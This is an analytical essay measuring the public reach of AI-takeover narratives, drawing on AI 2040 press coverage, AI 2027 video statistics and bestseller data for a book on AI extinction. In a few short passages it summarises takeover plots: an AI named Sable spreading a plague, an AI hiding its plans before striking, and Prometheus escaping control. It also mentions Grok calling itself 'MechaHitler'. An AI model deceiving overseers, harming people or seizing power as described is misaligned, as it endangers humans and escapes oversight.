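On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project released another big scenario, *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. No AI seizes power in the main plot, so it isn't really a takeover story. It is still the closest thing to a repeat of the *AI 2027* launch, because much of the team was the same and the website again combines a long scenario with a PDF and a collection of supplements.

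The team got into the press easily the second time. Axios, a news site popular with people who work in politics, saw the scenario before its release. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced the team by its previous work and mentioned that Vance had read that work. The article was mostly neutral, but pointed out that Congress was gridlocked and relations with China were tense. Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending the right thing even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

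Other coverage was more sceptical. Semafor, a news site, said the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", though its columnist liked the optimism and suggested that hope might win more support for AI safety than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that others could make the plan more inspiring. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid economic growth, called it "the buzzy continuation of AI 2027" and argued that one absurd premise was enough to dismiss the whole scenario. A friendlier summary for business readers, SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, quoted the company's founder, Paul Roetzer, as saying that Americans must not ignore the near-term part.

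Kevin Frazier, who had hosted the *AI 2027* episode for Lawfare, interviewed Kokotajlo again on a podcast in August and promised to make *AI 2040* required reading for his law students, a small audience. 80,000 Hours recorded an almost four-hour interview, mostly for people already interested in the subject. None of these outlets has a general audience like Glenn Beck's.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the AI blogger thezvi, collects dozens of reactions to the plan. Most of the praise came from AI safety researchers or people close to them. One admirer wanted somebody to turn the plan into a "Netflix-quality production" for "normies", which suggests that he didn't expect them to read it. Thezvi expected that most people who came across the plan would never read it and would know it only from a few sentences. The journalist Timothy B. Lee called it "so implausible to me that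 I'm not sure where to start".

This coverage shows that the team could get journalists' attention again, but not whether the public paid attention too. The newsletter post announcing *AI 2040* had 200 likes and 53 comments, but those counts are a poor measure of visits to the website. Without figures for those visits, there is no good basis for calling the second launch either a flop or a repeat success.

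Even full traffic figures would not make the comparison clean, because *AI 2040* is almost twice as long as its predecessor and has a less frightening plot. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explained that he had also written less of the text, and that the team left his name off partly so that he could discuss it freely with less risk of bad publicity. The authors had also thought harder about readers in Washington, and moved a passage on how to divide up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried it would put policymakers off.

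If *AI 2040* did reach fewer people, any of these changes could be the reason, or the public may have been less surprised by a second scenario. A larger audience would be just as hard to interpret, because AI was a much bigger news story by the summer of 2026 and the team was already famous. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that soon after the release, a thousand AI company employees had signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development. He found this very encouraging but did not say *AI 2040* had caused it.

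## Video retellings and what a view is worth

The most popular retelling of *AI 2027* is probably Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025), a 34-minute YouTube video released on 9 July 2025. Aric Floyd, a former actor, takes viewers through the plot, and Kokotajlo appears in an interview. It was the first long video on AI in Context, a channel that 80,000 Hours had just started to interest the wider public in the risks of AI.

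The team expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It got nearly two million in its first week, according to 80,000 Hours. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) that it had 8.9 million by December 2025, about 180 times the top of the forecast. In March 2026, Messinger and Floyd put the total at over 10 million in *New Video* (2026).

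Messinger's post also has figures for the channel's second video, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". That video is a useful comparison because it is about a real incident, not a takeover story.

| Figures for December 2025 | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 July 2025 | 2 October 2025 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
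| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Dividing $160,000 by 1.4 million hours gives the 11 cents. Only about $50,000 of the cost was direct spending. The rest is Messinger's estimate of the value of 450 hours of staff time, or roughly $240 an hour, so the real figure could easily be a few cents lower than 11.

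The 29% means the average view lasted just under ten minutes. If every viewer had either watched to the end or left immediately, the 1.4 million hours watched would equal about 2.5 million complete viewings. The true number must be lower, since many people leave in the middle. Still, the equivalent upper limit for the *AI 2027* website was only about 450,000 complete readings.

Messinger guesses, though, that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour on the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers are more passive and less likely to be the people the organisation wants. But they probably wouldn't have found 80,000 Hours without the videos. Matching one hour of reading would take between three hours of video, costing about 34 cents, and 300 hours, costing about $34. Messinger thinks even $34 compares well with other programmes.

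The same range makes it hard to compare the video with the original scenario. People spent about 745,000 hours on the *AI 2027* website in 2025. If an hour there is worth as much as an hour on the 80,000 Hours website, the video added between 0.6% and 63% of what the *AI 2027* website achieved.

### How many viewers were outsiders

80,000 Hours promoted the video in its newsletter, which has over 500,000 subscribers. The email, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, recommended the video even to readers who weren't considering a career in AI safety. Many subscribers must be in or close to the AI safety community, since they signed up for career advice from an organisation that considers AI the world's most pressing problem.

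But the newsletter can't directly explain most of the audience. If every subscriber had watched the video once, they would have accounted for less than 6% of its views by December. All traffic from outside YouTube came to 4%, or roughly 360,000 views. Nearly everyone else must have found the video on YouTube, mostly through its recommendations.

Messinger noticed that the click-through rate, the share of people who play a video when YouTube offers it to them, went up over time. Many of the first viewers came from the newsletter, so Messinger concluded that the people YouTube found liked the video even more than the newsletter readers did. If so, people didn't need to already know and trust 80,000 Hours to like the video.

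Another possible explanation for the rise is that strangers clicked more often because the video's title and thumbnail, the small picture that advertises it, kept getting better. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch, and tests them against one another for about six hours at a time. Messinger considered this testing crucial.

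YouTube also shows videos to people who are likely to watch them, rather than to a random sample of the public. For this video, that probably means people who already like videos about technology, science or the end of the world. Most of them would still be outsiders by the definition used here. Even if each viewer accounted for three views, the audience by December would have been about three million people, or six times the newsletter's list.

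The subscriber numbers also suggest that the audience extends beyond the AI safety community. When AI in Context passed 150,000 subscribers, it had more than three times as many as the main 80,000 Hours channel, so at least two-thirds of its subscribers didn't follow the main channel. In the 35,000 comments, some viewers made complaints that insiders seldom make, such as that language models are mere "prediction tools" and can't become superintelligent. Some guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he looked too perfect.

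### The BBC and other channels

BBC World Service released *AI2027* (2025), an eight-minute version of the scenario with scenes made by ordinary AI video tools, three weeks after Floyd's video. According to its description, the scenario had already led to "many viral videos". Gary Marcus criticises the scenario for just over a minute, and then Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, explains the alternative ending. Messinger calls the video an outlier success for the BBC, which presumably means it got far more views than the channel's videos usually do.

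The BBC's involvement may matter more than the video's view count. The BBC has viewers who have never heard of any AI safety organisation, and other outlets copy it. On 4 August, *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* (Kanchwala, 2025) described the BBC World Service video to readers of an Indian news site. The following January, a website for Chinese-speaking learners of English turned the video into a vocabulary lesson, with definitions of words like "eventually". People practising English vocabulary are clear examples of outsiders, although there may not have been many of them.

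*AI 2027* seems to be an unusually good subject for a video. The YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan made one about it that did 8.1 times as well as her average, according to Messinger. This ratio is more informative than a raw view count because it accounts for the size of the channel. But it is a hand-picked example, and *AI 2027* videos that did poorly are less likely to be cited.

The "MechaHitler" video offers a somewhat better test. It had the same presenter and a similar budget, and the popular science YouTuber Hank Green told his followers to watch it twice. Yet it got less than a third as many views as the *AI 2027* video. The *AI 2027* video had been out for three months longer, but it also got more views on most days after the "MechaHitler" video was released. Messinger suggested possible reasons, including a weaker emotional climax and the loss of novelty, and noted that people had shared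 the *AI 2027* video more in group chats. Two videos aren't enough to show which of these mattered most, but the difference fits the idea that a story about the future reaches more people than an account of something that has already happened.

By March 2026 the second video had also passed three million views, and 80,000 Hours had doubled its video staff, according to its *Half-year update* (2026).

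Ten million views is a lot for one video but a small share of what people watch about AI. *Memes > Doom*, a study of about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, found that they had over two billion views in total. Videos by people embracing AI outnumbered those by people resisting it by about three to one. Existential risk got only 8% of the views on the resisting videos, less than art theft, deepfakes or lost jobs. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk got about 2% of the total, or 40 million views.

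Many of the popular videos on existential risk showed well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton or summarised their views, so the message often came from insiders even when the audience was outside the field. The study used language models to classify the creators' views of AI, not the viewers', and as one reader commented, people also watch videos they hate.

View counts from different places don't mean the same thing either. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation post about the risk of extinction drew over 100 million views, as Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Floyd's video had a tenth as many in March. But if people spent an average of ten seconds on the post, they spent about 280,000 hours on it, a fifth of the time people had spent on the video by December 2025.

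### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to replace view counts with something more meaningful. GiveWell is an organisation that estimates how much good charities do per dollar. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted to do the same for AI safety, and started with YouTube because its data are fairly easy to get. Their formula is:

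*quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm*

The first three terms give the number of minutes people spent watching. The other three are weights that the evaluator chooses:

- **Qa is the quality of the audience.** A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more money, talent or influence counts for more. Abramovitch and Chen expected most values to be between 1 and 10, but suggested that an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a billion.
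- **Qf is the fidelity of the message,** meaning how important the message is and how well it comes across. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about a decade. If an evaluator would swap two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video gets 0.5.
- **Qm is the alignment of the message,** meaning how far the evaluator agrees with it. It runs from 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants people to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

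For Floyd's video in December 2025, 8.9 million views × 34 minutes × 0.29 is about 88 million viewer-minutes. Suppose that Qa is 4, the value Abramovitch and Chen gave Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. Suppose also that Qf is 0.5 and that Qm is 1 because the evaluator agrees entirely with the video. The result is 176 million quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, or 1,100 per dollar of the video's $160,000 cost.

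Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 per dollar. The example comes out higher partly because Floyd's video had only about half as many views in September, when they made their calculations. They also calculated that a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, at $8 million for 120 million viewers, buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting. The equivalent figure for Floyd's video was about 550 by December.

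Changing only the audience weight changes the answer enormously:

| Audience weight (Qa) | Where the number comes from | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the lowest that any channel received | 550 |
| 4 | Rational Animations | 1,100 |
| 7 | average American income relative to the world's | 1,900 |
| 12 | Robert Miles | 3,300 |
| 100 | the top of the normal range | 27,500 |

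If the president really is worth a billion, 21 seconds of presidential viewing would match everyone else's 1.4 million hours. People who think takeover stories matter because they reach the public could use this formula to confirm their view, and so could people who think the stories matter because they reach the powerful.

Abramovitch based the audience weights partly on asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event, and he admitted that this gave the sample a local and AI safety bias.

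This way of choosing the weight is a problem for anyone interested in outsiders, because it rewards channels that insiders already watch and gives a video no extra credit for reaching millions of new people. Michael Dickens, a commenter on the post, suggested that if a channel regularly gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, the extra 90,000 should count for more because they probably come from new people. Nearly all the viewers of Floyd's video would then count as new, because the channel had hardly any regular audience when the video came out. Abramovitch was less worried about reaching people who are already convinced, because he thinks people often need one to three years of exposure before they change careers.

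Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, proposed using advertising rates instead. Advertisers pay more to reach some audiences than others, so the rates at least don't depend on the evaluator's own opinion. But they reflect how likely an audience is to buy things, which is only loosely related to who might influence AI policy.

### Disputes over the data

Several people whose work Abramovitch and Chen had ranked objected to their numbers. Michael Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok, said they had underestimated his viewer-minutes by a factor of ten. With 4.15 million viewer-minutes for $26,000, he gets 160 per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for viewer-minutes but received only views, so he had to estimate. Trazzi answered that Abramovitch had sent the request on the day he and Chen planned to publish.

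They also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi counted only his four grant-funded weeks, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted every creator's unpaid weeks as well, because otherwise a creator could look more efficient by going without a salary for a while. Abramovitch seems right to include them, since the question is what it would cost to get more of the same videos.

Miles had an even bigger complaint, calculating that the authors had underrated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. They had put his costs at $1 million, but he could find only about $300,000 in grants. They had also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel, which had brought in most of his viewing time. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Even so, Miles's corrections to the data would change the estimate by about as much as the weight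 of 12 given to his audience.

Dickens questioned whether minutes were the right unit, because he suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217 and AI in Context second with 36. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had ever taken action because of a video lasting a minute or less. He thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly.

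Both were guessing, because neither had data on what viewers did. Another commenter compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. According to Trazzi, a video promoting the same campaign on the much larger Rational Animations channel produced fewer emails. He thought this was because Siliconversations had devoted its whole video to the request. The emails show that some YouTube viewers will act if asked directly, but not whether those viewers came from outside the AI safety community.

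### What the makers know about their viewers

Messinger wrote that the 80,000 Hours video team lacks "good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". In January 2026 a commenter who works on animal welfare asked what outcomes the team was evaluating, and pointed out that many people in that field want more documentaries even though they lack clear evidence that documentaries help animals. Messinger agreed, called this the team's biggest open question, and hoped to have a clearer answer within a quarter or two.

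No survey of the viewers seems to have come out since, and a survey wasn't the team's first priority. In the discussion of Abramovitch and Chen's ranking, Messinger had said the team wasn't yet focusing on the right target audience and was still finding out whether it could make good videos.

The existing evidence is mostly anecdotal. Someone who interviews important people told the team that *AI 2027* was the one thing that had "cut through". Two people in an AI safety group's chat said they would recommend the video to a friend who would only read or watch one thing about AI risk, so at least some insiders thought the video was worth sharing with outsiders.

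Visits to the 80,000 Hours website fell in 2025, a slightly discouraging sign given that the video directed viewers there for advice on what to do next. 80,000 Hours says this was mainly because it spent less on marketing its newsletter in the second half of the year, which is plausible. But the video didn't bring in enough traffic to make up for the cut.

Surveying viewers of Floyd's video would not be especially difficult. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about these dangers, has surveyed people who saw its articles and some YouTube videos. It reports that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and didn't change them back. Those surveys didn't cover Floyd's video, and they included only people who had agreed to take part.

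### A story without an argument

Some of the video's critics also worry about AI takeover. Matt Reardon complained, in Messinger's summary, that the video didn't make an argument, though he thought the "MechaHitler" video did better. The video shows viewers how AI could take over, but it may not give them a reason to think that it would.

Another critic, on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the video of implying that most AI experts agree with the scenario's main claims. The critic cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods alone was unlikely to lead to human-level AI. The survey doesn't quite refute the scenario, because a researcher could believe that AI needs new ideas and also expect them soon. The critic's other complaint, that viewers might finish the video without realising how heavily the forecast depends on its authors' intuitions,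 is harder to answer.

80,000 Hours told its newsletter subscribers that the video included "some criticisms and counterarguments". Many viewers who left after a few minutes would have missed some of them. Messinger listed "too speculative" among the common complaints without responding to it in detail.

The team started with a story because nobody knew the channel yet, and they thought a video about why AI might be an existential risk would need viewers who already trusted the channel. One commenter had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than a general argument with explicit assumptions. They were probably talking about different things, since people will watch a story by someone they don't trust without necessarily believing it.

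The channel's third video, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came closest to a full reply when it was released in March 2026. 80,000 Hours admits in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) that the first two videos had circled the big idea "without hitting it head-on". The third dramatises the Sable story but also explains the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and the video features people with a range of views on the book, including Congressman Bill Foster and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Floyd also tells viewers where the team disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares.

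Messinger and Floyd announced the video too early to give a view count, but the first comments on their post hint that the extra argument made it harder to follow. Jacob Peacock, who has researched documentaries about factory farming, liked the story but thought the video might be too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the team had tested it on one. Another commenter praised the narration but couldn't work out why Sable's virus stopped at 10%, or how Sable dealt with its competitors. If readers of an effective altruism forum had trouble following the video, newcomers on YouTube probably did too.

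## Bestseller lists and what they show

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on 16 September 2025 and made two New York Times bestseller lists dated 5 October, ranking seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. Forum posts and websites can't appear on these lists, and the book's rankings suggest that ordinary book buyers were interested. But a bestseller list measures a book's sales in one week, not how many people read it, and most of this book isn't a story.

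### How The New York Times makes its lists

Nobody outside The New York Times knows exactly how it compiles its bestseller lists. According to the paper's own description, quoted in an Esquire article that the blog beSpacific excerpted, it counts sales from Sunday to Saturday at tens of thousands of shops and online retailers. It keeps its sources confidential so that nobody can pressure booksellers or game the lists. HowStuffWorks' *The Non-science Behind The New York Times Best Sellers List* quotes a spokesperson who says that retailers also send "specific and confidential context" for their sales, which presumably includes whether one customer bought a hundred copies.

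A New York Times representative told NPR reporter Horowitz-Ghazi (2026) that the paper wants its lists to reflect "organic demand". Its editors therefore decide case by case whether to count bulk purchases. When they do, they can print a dagger beside the title, as they did for Donald Trump Jr.'s *Triggered*, according to Michigan Public (2019). Buyers can get around this. Electric Literature's *Are Conservative Titles Using Shady Tricks to Get Onto the Bestseller List?* describes people who phoned independent bookshops to check that they reported to the Times, then placed orders large enough to matter but too small to look like bulk purchases.

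A book can also have high first-week sales without any tricks. Shops normally report advance orders when the book comes out, so several months of orders count as one week's sales. Publishers know this, and Planet Money's *How to make a BOOK into a bestseller* (2026) describes a standard strategy for getting enough early sales.

A few thousand people who all order a book early can do more for its rank than a much larger number who buy it gradually. Suppose one book sells 1,000 copies a week for a year, and another sells 9,000 in its first week and 100 a week after that. The first sells 52,000 copies but probably never makes the list, while the second makes it immediately and sells about 14,000.

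### How many copies it sold

The book spent one week on the hardcover list. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), a copy of the 5 October list, shows it just below Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which had been on the list for 78 weeks. The book had dropped out of all fifteen places by the next list, The New York Times' *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025). MIRI (2025) had every reason to mention a long run in its year-end fundraising appeal, but it cited only the peak of number 7.

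MIRI gave no sales figure in that appeal, and no total seems to be public. However, we can work out an upper limit for one week from BookScan, which collects sales data from American shops and distributors. Publishers Weekly (2025) printed BookScan's ten bestselling hardcover nonfiction titles for the week ending 20 September. David McCullough's *History Matters* was ninth, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not on the list. *History Matters* had sold 15,205 copies by the end of the following week, 5,988 of them in that second week, according to Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025). It therefore sold 9,217 copies in its first week, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* must have sold fewer that week.

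The same subtraction gives a first-week figure for Matthew McConaughey's *Poems & Prayers*:

| Book | Times hardcover rank, 5 October | BookScan copies that week | Times hardcover rank, 12 October | BookScan copies that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *107 Days* (Kamala Harris) | not yet on sale | – | 1 | 170,124 |
| *Poems & Prayers* | 1 | 37,030 | 2 | 32,348 |
| *History Matters* | 5 | 9,217 | 10 | 5,988 |
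| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 8 | under 9,217 | not in the top 15 | under 3,694 |
| *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (Steven Pinker) | not yet on sale | – | 12 | under 3,694 |
| *Stories From a Stranger* (Hunter Prosper) | not yet on sale | – | 14 | 3,922 |

BookScan recorded fewer than 13,000 hardcover sales in the book's first twelve days. Its figures miss some shops and leave out e-books, audiobooks and foreign editions. E-books may have made up an unusually large share of sales, since the book ranked slightly higher on the combined print and e-book list than on the hardcover list, even though the combined list had more competitors.

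The drop in the second week was partly bad luck. Seven new books entered the hardcover list, and Jill Lepore's history of the US Constitution, which had been two places above Yudkowsky and Soares's book, fell to fifteenth. The Times's undisclosed ranking method may also have mattered. The Times ranked Pinker's book above Prosper's, although BookScan recorded more sales for Prosper's.

Converting copies into reading time makes the book easier to compare with the other takeover stories. Soares says in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that it has about 60,000 words, which take four hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 13,000 of those early buyers had finished it, they would have spent 52,000 hours reading, or about 7% of the time people spent on the *AI 2027* website in 2025. About 186,000 people would have to read the whole book to match the website. Later sales, audiobooks and library loans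 may have eventually brought the book to that level, but there is no public evidence that they did.

MIRI's accounts suggest that sales were good but not spectacular. The authors warned before publication that "unless the book dramatically exceeds our expectations, we won't ever see a dime". In December MIRI said it would make no net income from the book, which had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI didn't mind much, since it had wanted to raise an alarm rather than make money.

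Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions of the book were out by early 2026, and Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions were scheduled for March and April, according to 4o4 AI's *MIRI Newsletter 125*. The translations show that foreign publishers expected to find readers, but not whether they did. MIRI's list of the book's successes includes no foreign bestseller lists, even from Britain, where the book had its own edition.

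### The campaign for advance orders

MIRI asked its supporters to order *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* early. Its newsletter called advance orders "exceptionally helpful" and offered two online events only to people who had placed one: a conversation between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why, and a question session with both authors. The newsletter also invited graphic designers to compete to design the book's advertisements. Lightcone, which had built the *AI 2027* website, helped with the book's website and marketing.

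According to Scene Wiki's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's team also asked Scott Alexander to tell Astral Codex Ten readers they could order it, and he passed the request on.

*Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by a MIRI employee, told supporters that American orders counted most, that buying around ten copies was fine, and that an order of more than fifty could count against the book. MIRI also discouraged people from buying copies purely to inflate the numbers. This was much more honest than the schemes Electric Literature describes, and most publishers would do the same if their authors had such loyal readers. But it was still an organised attempt to get a book onto a list that is supposed to measure organic demand.

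The only public figure for advance orders, about 5,000, is second-hand. It comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum before publication, *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?*, which repeated what someone had said in a question session. A commenter said their group had ordered fifty copies for Mox, a San Francisco venue where Soares would be signing books, and encouraged other groups to hold similar events.

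Five thousand orders is a small number compared with the audiences of insiders' websites and newsletters. LessWrong had 4.2 million users in 2025, so orders from one in every 840 of them would have been enough to reach that total. Orders from one in every hundred subscribers to the 80,000 Hours newsletter would also have been enough.

The share of the first week's hardcover sales that those orders account for depends on how many of the 5,000 were for American hardcovers, rather than e-books, audiobooks or copies sold abroad, and on how far below 9,217 the first week's sales were. Neither number is known. The second column below uses 9,217, the highest possible sales figure, and the third uses an invented figure of 7,000.

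| Share of the 5,000 orders that were American hardcovers | Share of first-week sales, if the book sold 9,216 | Share of first-week sales, if it sold 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 71% |
| Three-quarters | 41% | 54% |
| Half | 27% | 36% |

Advance orders probably made up between a quarter and three-quarters of first-week sales. The share could be higher, because people kept ordering after the question session. Without any advance orders, the book might still have narrowly made the list. If it sold 9,216 copies and 5,000 of them were advance orders, the other 4,216 would have been slightly more than the sales that put Prosper's book in fourteenth place a week later.

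This doesn't show how many first-week sales the campaign caused. Many of the people who ordered in July would have bought the book on publication day anyway. Others would have bought it by Christmas, and the campaign moved those sales into the first week. It added sales only from people who would not otherwise have bought the book.

Insiders probably placed most of the advance orders, because people were asking for those orders through MIRI's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten and the Effective Altruism Forum, which mostly reach readers who already take AI takeover seriously. But not all the early buyers were insiders. The book had billboards and a mainstream publisher, and some people must have ordered it because they had heard of one of its endorsers.

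The forum post also claimed that another 20,000 advance orders would make the book number one. That probably would not have been enough, since McConaughey's book sold 37,030 copies that week. A determined community could buy enough copies to reach eighth place, but reaching first would have taken far more buyers.

### Signs of a wider readership

The endorsements were probably more useful to outsiders than to insiders, who already had opinions of Yudkowsky. Someone who sees a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a shop has to decide quickly whether the authors are cranks, and praise from a former Federal Reserve chairman helps. MIRI also counts Whoopi Goldberg, the commentator Matt Yglesias and Steve Bannon among the book's endorsers, and very few people follow all three.

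Press coverage went well beyond technology columns. In launch week, MIRI could already cite an excerpt in The Atlantic, an appearance by Soares on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, and a place on a list of autumn books from AARP, an organisation for older Americans whose members are very different from the average LessWrong reader. Other coverage came from Kevin Roose, who had already written The New York Times' column on *AI 2027*. He profiled Yudkowsky for the paper and interviewed him on Hard Fork.

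Outlets including The Guardian, Bloomberg and The Times of London reviewed or discussed the book. MIRI says journalists' reactions were often polarised, with some calling it a must-read and others dismissing it. People still learn about a book from a hostile review, so the split doesn't matter much for reach, as opposed to persuasion. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quoted Collier, one of the book's sharper critics, granting that it was more up-to-date and accessible.

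Year-end lists are better evidence of outside interest than the bestseller rank, because advance orders can't put a book on them. The New Yorker and The Guardian both put the book among the best of 2025, according to Barnes & Noble's listing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. So did Booklist, a magazine that many American librarians use when deciding what to buy. Audible, which sells audiobooks, included it in its own selection. These choices reflect the views of editors rather than the public, but the editors had hundreds of other books to choose from and no obvious reason to favour MIRI.

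Library waiting lists would be a good test of general interest. Borrowing a book does little for its place on the Times list, so organised supporters have less reason to join them. Booklist's choice makes it likely that many libraries bought copies, but it does not show whether people borrowed them.

There are also a few signs of who is reading the book. MIRI (2025) noticed a *Guardian* interview in which Kathryn Bigelow, who won an Academy Award for directing *The Hurt Locker*, was reading it. Barnes & Noble's booksellers recommend it to anyone "unsure how AI will impact you", a pitch aimed at people outside the field, though they write such notes to sell books.

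Far more people heard the authors in interviews than bought the book in its first weeks. MIRI says the interviews, including ones with Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and Hank Green, had millions of views. Even one million views would be more than seventy-five times the maximum number of hardcovers sold in the first twelve days, so most people who know the book's argument have probably not read it.

This evidence makes it implausible that only insiders read the book. Insiders probably accounted for much of the first week's sales, but journalists, interviewers and editors then kept bringing the book to the attention of people who had never heard of MIRI. It is unknown how many of those people bought it.

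### The story inside the book

The takeover story fills only three of the book's fourteen chapters, after six chapters of argument and before five on how to respond. The publisher's description mentions the story only in the phrase "one possible extinction scenario", between the evidence and the proposals for survival.

Sable, the story's AI, causes a plague that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medical treatment and to do the work of those who died. They give AI systems more computers and robots until Sable can do without humans. This is a better answer than Gwern's to the readers who asked who would repair the data centres after Clippy had won. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one possibility, and their main argument doesn't depend on its details. They think humanity would lose to a much smarter opponent even though nobody can predict the winning moves.

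A few reviews, including The Spectator's and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, singled out the Sable chapters. But much of the praise for the book's storytelling was for stories that support its argument without depicting an AI takeover. A reviewer whom MIRI quoted on social media called the parables that open many chapters "very well told". The geneticist George Church admired the storytelling about past disasters, such as the career of the man who invented both leaded petrol and Freon.

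The Atlantic's excerpt came from the second chapter, which explains that engineers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. MIRI chose the same idea, in the phrase "grown, not crafted", as its example of one from the book that had entered public discussion, and didn't mention Sable. So the book's success is good evidence that a blunt argument about extinction can find a mainstream publisher and an audience, but little evidence about the appeal of takeover stories. *AI 2027* is a better test of that appeal because it is almost entirely a story.

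Readers who gave up on the book early would have missed the story of Sable. That story may well have reached more people through AI in Context's video than through the printed book.

### Earlier and rival books

Two earlier bestsellers had brought AI takeover to general readers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to help them, without first working out how to tame it. Later it sketches a four-phase takeover, with no characters and hardly any plot, in which an AI improves itself, hides its plans while it gathers strength, and then strikes. The book is a dense work of philosophy from a university press, yet it reached seventeenth place on the Times' list of science books in August 2014. That month Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and recommended the book on Twitter, which probably brought it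 more readers than the fable did.

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) was a New York Times bestseller, and Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018. It opens with a story in which a secretive group called the Omega Team builds an AI named Prometheus. Prometheus first earns money doing small online jobs for Amazon, then makes hit films, runs news channels and steers elections until the team controls the world. Humans give the orders throughout, so this is only partly a takeover story, although Tegmark later describes how Prometheus might escape and take over by itself.

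Tegmark's Omega story begins within the first twenty pages of his book, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares put their Sable story in the middle of theirs. The Omega story may therefore have reached a larger share of its book's buyers, but without sales figures for both books, nobody can say which story reached more people. Tegmark has endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling it the most important book of the decade.

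*The Nerd Reich*, by the journalist Gil Durán, is a more recent book from outside the AI safety community. It came out on 18 August 2026 and investigates the antidemocratic beliefs of technology billionaires, according to its publisher (Simon & Schuster, *The Nerd Reich*, 2026). Durán announced in his newsletter, also called The Nerd Reich, that the book debuted at number 3 in hardcover nonfiction. That is five places higher than Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached.

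Durán also had organised supporters. He thanked the newsletter's readers for ordering in advance, buying in the first week, asking their libraries for the book and telling others about it. His publisher also got him onto *Fresh Air*, a national radio programme, in launch week. His success suggests that a campaign among loyal online readers is an ordinary way for a new author to make the list, and that books that appeal to anger at technology companies can sell at least as well as books that appeal to fear of their products.

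The two books faced different competition, so the gap between number 3 and number 8 doesn't measure how much better one sold than the other. The fifth-place book on the Times hardcover list sold 9,217 copies in one week of September 2025, while the fifth-place book a week later, Priscilla Presley's memoir, sold 13,621. AI had also become a much bigger political issue by August 2026.

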